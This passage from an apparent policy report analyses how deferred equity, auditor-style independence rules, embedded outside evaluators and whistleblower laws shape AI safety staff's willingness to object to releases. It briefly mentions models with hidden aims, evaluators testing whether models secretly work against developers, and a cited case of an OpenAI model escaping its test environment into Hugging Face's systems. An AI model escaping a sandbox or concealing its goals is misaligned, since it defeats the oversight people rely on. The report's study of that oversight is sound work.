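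In the model, the effect of deferral depends on how good the manager's other job offers are. If they are good enough, moderate deferral reliably makes the manager put more effort into controlling risk. This is roughly because the bank has to offer a large package to keep the manager anyway, and can make more of it conditional on avoiding a disaster. If the other offers are poor, the bank may prefer to pay for less care, and the effect depends on how quickly evidence about the risks emerges. Very long compulsory deferral always reduces the manager's effort, because it makes careful work too expensive for the bank to reward.

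AI executives and senior researchers have excellent outside offers, so moderate deferral might make them more careful. The model applies less well to evaluators, whose main difficulty is telling powerful colleagues about a risk that someone else wants to take.

In the PRA's analysis of recent cases at banks, 70% of the bad outcomes from risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, and less than half within three. The PRA used this to justify a four-year minimum deferral period when some respondents wanted three. The other 30% come to light too late for malus on a four-year award, which leaves only clawback.

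Gradual vesting further reduces how much pay malus can cancel. If the problem in the £1 million example were discovered after 40 months, only £117,000 of the bonus, or 12%, would still be unvested. No comparable figures exist for AI releases, where a security failure might appear within days but a model's hidden aims might go undetected for years.

Evidence on actual behaviour is harder to interpret, because European countries introduced pay rules while they were also making banks hold more capital. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) found that after the UK brought in its pay code, British banks contributed less to risk across the financial system, but more of their chief executives left without being forced out. This fits the view that deferral can reduce risk-taking and make a job less attractive. But chief executives are a small group with unusual alternatives, and the rules also cover people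 well below them. Hoffmann and colleagues (2019) put the number affected at Barclays alone at 1,641.

### Why long deferral suits traders better than checkers

A trader's decision can lose money years after it earns a bonus, and the trader can reduce that risk by making safer trades. Deferral lets the firm see more of the results before it settles the bonus. An evaluator, however, doesn't decide how the company acts on their findings. If malus applies when the company's performance falls, an evaluator could lose pay because executives ignored a correct warning, just as they could if the bonus pool shrank.

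Longer deferral also gives the evaluator more to lose by objecting. In the earlier example, the evaluator receives $1 million of equity every year, vesting over four years, and has $2.5 million unvested just after a new award. If each award instead vested from the third year to the seventh, as awards did for some British senior managers before the 2025 reform, the unvested equity would be $5 million. With a 20% chance of dismissal for objecting, the expected loss would double from $500,000 to $1 million.

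The longer schedule gives the company three more years to discover that the evaluator hid a result. For most evaluators, who hide nothing, it only increases the pay they would lose if dismissed, because ordinary good-leaver terms do not cover someone dismissed after an objection.

A company could defer its executives' pay for seven years and pay its evaluators mostly in cash. It would then have less deferred pay to cancel if an evaluator turned out to be dishonest, so it would have to rely on a narrow clawback for falsified or concealed results.

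## Pay rules for external auditors, evaluators and trustees

A bank's compliance officer may own shares in the bank and so gain a little when its profits rise. Audit law bars the outside accountants who check a company's accounts from holding any stake in that company. AI developers have begun to rely on people in a position similar to these auditors, including Anthropic's trustees and the outside evaluators who work in the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI.

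### What auditors may not own or earn

The main American rules are in Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X. Many other countries base theirs on the accounting profession's international code of ethics.

| | US rule | International code |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the client | None for the firm, the audit team, their superiors, partners in the lead partner's office, or their spouses and dependants | Much the same |
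| Fees that depend on a result | None for any service to an audit client | None for the audit, and limits for other services |
| Pay for selling the client other services | Audit partners may not receive it | Key audit partners may not receive it |
| Rotation of the lead partner | Five years on, five off | Seven years on, five off |
| Joining the client | A year's wait for jobs overseeing the accounts | Key partners wait until the client has published at least 12 months of accounts that they did not audit |

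The ban on shares removes the ownership effect, because an auditor who exposes false accounts holds no client shares that could fall in value as a result. The American rule also bars a client from investing in its auditor.

Even when a ban is clear, someone has to check that people follow it. In 2000 an independent consultant reported more than 8,000 breaches of the ownership and related rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, and nearly half the firm's partners had admitted at least one. Many breaches were minor, and the rules then covered more people than they do now, but the firm could not have known how independent its auditors were without checking their investments.

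Contingent fees would give an auditor a financial stake in a client even if it owned no shares. A firm that earned an extra $1 million if a client's share offering went ahead would have a reason to approve the accounts.

The rule on selling other services followed the collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. An audit partner whose bonus grows with consulting sales has to keep the client's executives happy to make the next sale.

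Rotation limits the time a partner has to become friends with the client's finance director, and it brings in a successor who has no earlier judgements to defend. Waiting periods make it harder for an auditor to earn a job at the client by being lenient. The international code also requires firms to have audit staff report job negotiations with a client, so that the firm can take them off the audit.

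### The separation of audit and consulting in Britain

At a large accounting firm, an audit partner can benefit from consulting profits without selling any consulting services, because the partners share the firm's income. In 2020 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, asked the four largest firms to separate the running of their audit practices from the rest of the firm by June 2024.

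Suppose a firm's 400 audit partners bring in £200 million of profit and its 600 consulting partners bring in £600 million. If all 1,000 share equally, each receives £800,000, and £120 million of the consulting profit goes to the audit partners. Under the FRC's principles, the audit partners' total pay should not persistently exceed what the audit practice contributes, so their average would fall to £500,000. Each audit partner's pay should depend above all on the quality of their audits. A board with a majority of independent members oversees the practice, including its pay policy.

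Separation gives audit partners less reason to protect the firm's consulting business, but it also makes them more dependent on audit fees. A partner who loses a large audit client can no longer rely on consulting income to replace the lost fees.

In 2019/20, FRC inspectors rated 67% of the audits they examined at the largest firms as good or needing only limited improvement. By 2022/23 the figure was 77%. The rise is weak evidence that separation improved audits, because the firms were also spending more on quality and dropping risky clients, and had not yet finished separating. The grades do give a firm something to base a partner's pay on besides colleagues' opinions, but nobody grades AI evaluations in this way.

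### How partners' pay affects their audits

Firms differ in how widely they share profits. If a client brings in $2 million of profit a year and ten partners in one office share it equally, losing the client costs each of them $200,000 a year. If 1,000 partners share it, each loses $2,000.

Trompeter (1994) gave audit partners at large American firms a hypothetical dispute with a client over its reported income. Partners whose pay depended more closely on keeping local clients were less likely to insist on a lower figure. Trompeter did not assign partners to pay schemes at random, so firms with local profit-sharing may also have attracted more commercially minded people.

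Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, looked for signs that American auditors were lenient with clients who might buy more services. They found that before the reforms of the early 2000s, audit quality was lower among clients who at first bought little besides the audit and then increased their spending, but they found no such pattern afterwards. The reforms banned many of these services as well as restricting partners' pay, so the difference cannot be attributed to the change in pay alone.

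Both studies suggest that an auditor can be biased without owning a single share. Expecting future income from the client is enough.

### The client still pays the fee

Audit law only partly removes that expectation. American listed companies must let a committee of independent directors, rather than executives, hire the auditor and set the fee. But the company still pays for the audit, and the committee can still choose another firm.

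Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where the law required outside auditors to measure pollution. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who reported 7% of particulate readings as above the legal limit. When independent teams repeated the measurements, 59% were above the limit.

For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things together, so the central fund may account for only part of the improvement. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI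 model.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers contribute to a similar fund for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene its founding members to start the fund. A company could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with a larger fee, but the developers as a group might still influence a fund that their own industry body had set up.

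AI evaluators would depend heavily on a few clients. The international code requires extra safeguards when a listed client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, and generally requires the firm to resign after five years. An evaluator with four equally large clients would get 25% of its income from each. It would need at least seven such clients to keep each one below 15%, and there are hardly that many frontier developers.

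### Anthropic's trustees

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's board, face a ban on ownership like the one for auditors, though they have much more formal power. They hold no equity, do not share in profits and are paid only for their time and service, Anthropic said when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined. A trustee who supports delaying a release therefore has no unvested pay to lose and no shares that could fall in price.

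The Trust's own stake is a special class of stock with very limited economic rights. Its value lies in its votes, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers.

The trustees' position is less secure than their pay terms suggest. They serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive before choosing their successors. A large enough majority of stockholders, who have a financial interest in the company that the trustees lack, can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In its original account of the Trust, Anthropic called this provision a "failsafe" for an experimental structure.

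Trustees also depend on others for information. They can request information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, but Morley and colleagues note that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, is an AI safety researcher. But the four whom Anthropic named when Bernanke joined have backgrounds in global health, national security, law, policy and economics, and they may struggle to notice if a safety team has softened a report.

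The restriction on equity applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. Anthropic points out that companies often pay directors in shares. A director with a large holding could face the conflict of interest that the Trust was meant to avoid.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

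METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free computing from AI companies in the form of tokens (the units in which companies meter model use), which it uses for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Tokens for testing a company's model resemble the desk that a client lends its auditor, but tokens for unrelated research are closer to a gift. The international audit code bans gifts from clients unless they are trivial.

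Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but it can require redactions. From August to October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative.

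METR had worked under terms that looked worse, but less of its text was removed. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto the whole of a review that METR published in October, yet it redacted nothing. The October review relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had written, and a company has more to remove when an outsider learns more.

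A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, so its freedom from financial interests matters more than if they could check the evidence themselves.

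### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the clearest terms. Neither the lab nor its staff take payment from OpenAI for their six-week assessment pilot with the company, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace and devices. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

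Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version, including any findings redacted from the public one. This resembles the way an auditor reports directly to a company's independent directors.

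Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, takes the opposite view on fees. It generally charges clients a fair market price because it believes an evaluation industry must cover its costs to last. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. These rules are close to those for auditors and leave a similar weakness, because the evaluator still depends on clients who can stop paying.

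Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is the hardest of the four to call independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. An American rule bars audit firms from accepting investment from a company whose accounts they check, but it does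 not cover investment from that company's competitors.

### Job offers and old shares

A ban on equity does not cover equity that an evaluator hopes to receive. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that one evaluator on METR's study of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The study used a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Despite the job talks, "no" was an accurate answer to the checklist's question about whether staff simultaneously work for the company or a direct competitor.

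An outside evaluator who wants a job at the company can have as much to lose from criticizing it as an employee does. Suppose the evaluator has a 40% chance of a job that comes with a $4 million grant, and a harsh report would halve that chance. The report then costs the evaluator $800,000 on average. In the earlier base case, an employee with $5 million of company equity faced an expected cost of $783,000 for objecting.

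Bak-Coleman compares the checklist with the rules of scientific journals. The journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months, which would cover an evaluator who had recently worked or consulted for the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. A cool-off period reduces but does not eliminate the value of a future job, since the evaluator can still apply when the period ends.

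Former employees often know best how a lab works, and they may still own its shares. An accountant who joins an audit team can sell a client's stock the same day, but someone who has left a private AI company usually has to wait for a tender offer. A strict ban on evaluators owning shares in the lab would make that person give the shares away or stay off the evaluation. The ban would work better at Anthropic, because its former staff will be able to sell freely once the lock-up ends.

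### Less to lose, and less to go on

An outside evaluator who is not in job talks with an AI company and holds no shares in it can publish a damaging finding about it at almost no personal financial cost. But the company can decline to invite the evaluator's organisation back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He adds that METR's social ties to AI company staff would probably disqualify it under the independence standards applied to auditors.

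The objection about authority is sound, because a company can end an evaluator's access but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Still, ending METR's access after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which has advertised the arrangement. A company could more easily hurt an evaluator by narrowing its next project or approving access slowly. Transluce's promise to publish refused requests would make these tactics harder to hide.

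Refusing fees doesn't remove this dependence. A nonprofit whose reputation and donations depend on access to AI labs may fear losing that access as much as an audit firm fears losing a client. Its individual researchers are better protected, because none of them would lose millions of dollars if the relationship ended.

Outsiders also see much less than employees do. Six METR staff at a company of about 5,300 amount to one for every 880 employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model can miss dangers that appeared during training or internal use. Employees who worked on the model may know where to look for them.

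*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research suggesting that staff sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they had not raised with senior management. But under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard and may be able to guess who said it. So that employee's equity is still at risk, even though Apollo's evaluators have none at stake.

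## Laws and company policies against using pay to punish objections

When an employee at an AI company loses equity after raising a concern, the equity agreement usually determines whether the company was entitled to take it. Most American employers may dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and dismissed staff normally lose their unvested equity. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but each protects only certain people and certain kinds of report, and none of the main ones mentions equity.

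### What contract law lets a company take

A company can usually cancel unvested equity legally because the employee hasn't yet met the conditions for receiving it. The California Supreme Court used this reasoning in Schachter v. Citigroup (2009), where a stockbroker had taken part of his pay in restricted stock and resigned before it vested. California employers must pay all earned wages when a job ends, but the court held that the stockbroker had not earned the shares. Some courts allow a claim if the employee can prove that the employer dismissed them purely to avoid an approaching payment.

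Vested equity is harder to take. The agreement must expressly allow it, and California limits when employers can take back wages they have paid. The state also voids most restrictions on working for a competitor. In Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley (1965), its Supreme Court struck down a clause that ended a retired employee's pension if he joined a competitor.

Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI Group are incorporated, has instead made it easier to withhold deferred pay from people who leave for competitors. In Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie (January 2024), its Supreme Court let a partnership do this to former partners without asking whether the restriction was reasonable. In LKQ v. Rutledge (December 2024), the court extended the ruling to a company's RSU agreements. It reasoned that such a clause leaves people free to compete as long as they give up the money.

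If an agreement lets a company take back vested equity from people who join a competitor, an evaluator who loses a dispute at one AI developer and moves to another could keep that equity under California law but lose it under Delaware law. People who live and work in California can generally reject a contract term that applies another state's law, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it. Staff elsewhere may not have that option.

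Both Delaware rulings were about competition. A company might argue that the same reasoning covers a clause that cancels equity for public criticism, since the employee could have kept the equity by staying quiet. That argument should fail if a whistleblower law protects what the employee said, because such laws generally override private contracts.

### Who and what the whistleblower laws cover

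The next table compares the five most relevant laws and one bill.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Which losses it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone who wants to contact the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A possible breach of securities law | None directly, but the SEC can penalise the company |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Any discrimination in the terms of employment |
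| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | A breach of any law or regulation | Any retaliation |
| California's SB 53 | Staff of frontier developers who assess or manage critical safety risks | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Any retaliation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law on AI, or a poor response to a serious danger | Any discrimination during or after employment |
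| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and others | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Any retaliation, including lost income and poor appraisals |

Apart from Rule 21F-17, these measures protect some reports made inside the company as well as reports to the authorities. The American measures generally don't protect statements to journalists or the public, so they would not have covered Daniel Kokotajlo's public criticism of OpenAI or Jacob Coxon's announcement on X.

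### Securities law and the complaint about OpenAI

Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that a silencing agreement violates the rule even if it never silences anyone. The rule therefore suits a case like OpenAI's threat to cancel vested units, which the company never carried out.

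In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relays a Washington Post report, they said the agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and that OpenAI made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people at AI companies, notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any action. The SEC does not usually confirm investigations, so its silence is little evidence of whether the complaint has merit.

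A penalty might not have cost OpenAI much. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards. The SEC's largest penalty under its whistleblower protection rule in the 2024 financial year was $18 million, but that was for J.P. Morgan's agreements with customers. These fines also don't restore equity to an employee who has lost it.

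Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does give the employee a claim. It covers listed companies, so Anthropic's staff gained its protection with the November 2026 listing, while OpenAI's staff would gain it only when OpenAI lists. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report that officials read the section narrowly until Congress amended it in 2010. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary.

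For safety staff, the main limitation of section 806 is that the report has to be about fraud or securities rules. Suppose an Anthropic evaluator finds that a model failed a test the company told investors it had passed. Telling a supervisor should count as a protected report. If the company had told investors the truth and released the model anyway, the evaluator would probably have no claim under section 806. Anthropic's prospectus already warns of catastrophic risks in general terms, which makes it harder to argue that the company hid them.

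The Dodd-Frank Act offers double back pay to people who suffer retaliation for reporting securities violations. The Supreme Court held in Digital Realty v. Somers (2018) that the Act's protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An evaluator who follows company policy and raises a problem internally first therefore has weaker protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

### Reports of danger in California, Congress and the EU

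LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect someone who reports a serious public danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 partly fills this gap, but its danger test covers only risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify. Evaluators should still qualify because assessing these risks is their job, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not.

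SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so a California employee outside the safety team who reports such a breach should be able to rely on section 1102.5. This also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw this might have struggled to show a risk of $1 billion in damage, but could have met the bill's lower standard.

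The bill's wording has a weakness, however, because it covers a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger. The employee has to show both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one. If executives held a meeting about an evaluator's warning and released the model anyway, a court would have to decide whether the meeting was enough.

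The U.S. Senate referred the bill to a committee in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* recorded no further action by June 2026. That month, senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, and in August they were still asking Congress to improve the text.

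A new federal law could also weaken state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, which could include SB 53 depending on the final wording. In a joint letter with other whistleblower groups, Transparency International U.S. (2025) supported the Senate bill but refused to accept it in exchange for a ban on state AI laws, because employees would have fewer violations to report.

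The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It is the most useful of these laws for someone who fears a smaller top-up grant, because it lists a negative performance assessment as a form of retaliation. Once a person shows that they made a protected report and then suffered a loss, the employer must prove that the loss had a different and justified cause. But many internal safety staff at American developers work outside the EU, and the directive may not protect them.

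### Whether lost equity counts as retaliation

The American laws forbid retaliation in broad terms that could cover cancelling units, withholding a top-up grant or excluding someone from a share sale. The Senate bill's reference to "post-employment" terms is especially relevant to share sales, since former staff may need the company's permission to sell. But Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled, and Sayidali and colleagues fear that a court could treat the value of a private company's shares as too speculative to award.

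Whether back pay includes equity makes a large difference to what a successful claimant receives. Suppose a company unlawfully dismisses an evaluator who earns a $500,000 salary and has $1 million of equity vesting each year, and the evaluator wins the case two years later. The evaluator has lost $3 million. Double back pay under the Senate bill would be $2 million if only salary counts and $6 million if equity also counts. A court could add the lost equity to the smaller sum as compensatory damages, but the evaluator could not rely on this when deciding whether to object.

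Both groups want Congress to name equity in the bill. Gitau and colleagues also propose a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. This would help someone whom the company dismisses soon after a report, but if a manager waits for the annual review, the punishment could easily fall outside the 90 days.

The bill may not protect staff at METR, an outside evaluator, against the companies they evaluate. It defines an employer as someone who pays the person for their work, and METR has refused fees from those companies.

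### OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting policies

Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets up one process for reporting misconduct and another for safety concerns. Reports of either kind can go to the compliance team, which also runs an anonymous reporting line.

The company investigates reports of misconduct and aims to acknowledge each one within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Investigators gather documents, interview people and discuss their findings with staff such as HR, then report to the appropriate manager, who agrees on the outcome.

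Under the policy, a safety concern gets a review rather than a formal investigation. The compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. If they conclude that the company has made a business decision properly, they can close the matter even if the model is dangerous.

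The line between the two processes is unclear. The policy lists failure to comply with OpenAI's safety framework as a safety concern, but treats an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct. An evaluator who discovers that a team skipped a required test may not know whether it did so on purpose, and the team's intent could determine whether anyone investigates.

OpenAI prohibits "any adverse action" against people who raise concerns in good faith. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and isolation, but not cuts to pay or equity. The policy excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Managers need to be able to criticise poor work by someone who has raised a concern, but if performance ratings determine the size of top-up grants, this exclusion protects the easiest way to cut an evaluator's pay, which is to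 give them a low rating.

The company may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after it closes some investigations. If it closes one in March and sets top-up grants in December, the check will come too early to catch retaliation through those grants. The policy doesn't extend this follow-up to safety concerns unless the employee separately reports retaliation. It mentions former employees only in its EU appendix, so it gives a former evaluator in San Francisco no assurance about future share sales.

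AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. AIWI found no commitment in the policy to several SB 53 requirements, including monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may meet these requirements in practice without mentioning them in the policy. AIWI also doubts that staff could go to court to enforce the promise against retaliation, because employment contracts usually preserve the company's right to dismiss people at will.

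Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, while other policies cover legal violations and other misconduct, according to AIWI. It seems to let outside research partners and evaluators file reports, as well as employees and directors. Under the framework described earlier, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer go to the board.

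Anthropic can change what counts as a breach by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. If it drops a commitment, an evaluator who thinks the change is reckless has no breach to report.

The companies that adopted these policies had resisted legislation. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

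### The difficulty of proving retaliation

Even under a law that favours employees, an employee has to connect the lost pay to their objection. Suppose 15% of evaluators normally receive a low rating, and objecting to a release raises the chance to 40%. Out of 100 who object, 40 would get a low rating, including 15 who would have got one anyway, and none of the 40 could tell from the rating alone whether they were punished for objecting.

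Under Section 806 and the Senate bill, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Even so, the best evidence is how the company rated everyone else, and an employee may have to sue to see those ratings.

An evaluator who loses a $1 million top-up may decide not to sue their employer. They still have a job and perhaps $2 million of unvested equity, and a lawsuit could put both at risk. Dismissed colleagues have less to lose, so courts are likely to hear more cases about dismissals than about smaller grants.

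Trevor Murray's case shows how long even a dismissal claim can take. Murray was a strategist at the Swiss bank UBS. His job was similar to an evaluator's, since he had to give an independent opinion on something his colleagues wanted to sell, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to change his reports, and the bank dismissed him in 2012. A jury found in his favour, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to prove that UBS intended to retaliate. A lower court then ordered a new trial in 2025, 13 years after the dismissal.

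A senior safety executive at OpenAI lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. Employees who know only these public statements can't tell who is right, and some may decide that objecting is too risky.

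### Rewards for reporting

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects because of their information, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. A similar scheme for AI could help offset the equity that evaluators might lose.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of notable cases. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered career damage. At least 87% appeared to have moral motives, while 27% appeared to have financial ones. Only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that rewards are ineffective.

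The sample also leaves out those who stayed silent, the people a reward would need to persuade. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to compensate by looking at colleagues who had not come forward. They recommend paying a larger percentage of fines than the SEC does, unless the fines are high enough for the SEC's percentage to make up for the careers that AI whistleblowers may sacrifice.

In the 2024 financial year, the SEC paid about $255 million in whistleblower awards to 47 people. Two of them received $98 million, and the other 45 averaged about $3.5 million. An award of $3.5 million could cover the whole loss for the hypothetical evaluator described earlier, who has $3 million of unvested equity, but might not for the median Anthropic employee, who has an estimated $10 million of equity.

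Awards are also rare. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips that year, or more than 500 for each person it paid. Many tips are worthless, so an evaluator with good documents would have better odds than the average tipster. In the base case, objecting costs the evaluator $783,000 on average, so the evaluator would need at least a 22% chance of winning a $3.5 million award to break even.

Fines under AI safety laws aren't yet large enough to fund such awards. SB 53 offers no reward, and the Senate bill wouldn't create one either. Even if California paid out 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the evaluator would receive $300,000, a tenth of the unvested equity at stake. Matching the full $3 million at that rate would require a $10 million fine.

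Many safety staff might be ineligible for whistleblower awards. The SEC generally excludes people whose main job is compliance or internal audit, with exceptions such as for those who reported internally and then waited 120 days. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI scheme might also treat auditors differently because they already have strong incentives to report wrongdoing. Those incentives are weaker for an evaluator who is paid mostly in company stock.

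A reward paid from fines cannot help someone who warns about a danger that breaks no law, because there is no fine to share. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that donors replace half the money a whistleblower loses. In the base case, this would reduce the expected cost of objecting from $783,000 to $433,000. For Kokotajlo, who risked about $1.7 million, donors would have needed to promise $850,000. A similar promise to someone with $10 million at risk would cost donors up to $5 million, and they would have to decide for themselves whether the warning justified the payment.

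## Designs AI developers could adopt

The law leaves most decisions about an evaluator's equity to the contract, so a developer that wants its safety staff to speak freely can start by changing the contract. It could adopt any of eight designs. Four (formula-based top-up grants, pay after a safety dispute, clawback from leaders who retaliate, and an outside panel) are original suggestions that adapt terms from banks and executive contracts. The other four have precedents at AI companies or support in published work.

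### 1. Vested equity that the company cannot take back

The stock agreement would make vested equity the holder's own property, which the company could not cancel or buy back without the holder's consent. This would remove most of the threat to safety staff's independence that comes from the company's power over pay they have already earned.

The evaluator in the base case has $3 million in unvested pay and $2 million that is vested but unsold. Objecting carries a 20% chance of dismissal and a 5% chance of losing vested pay. A contract term that cut this 5% to zero would lower the expected cost of objecting, L, from $783,000 to $684,000. The term would have been worth far more to staff leaving OpenAI before May 2024.

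OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units was a step towards this design, and Press Herald (2024) reported that by August 2024 Altman was describing the cancellation provisions as "voided". A company can still restore such provisions when it rewrites its stock agreement, so the term should also bar changes without the holder's consent.

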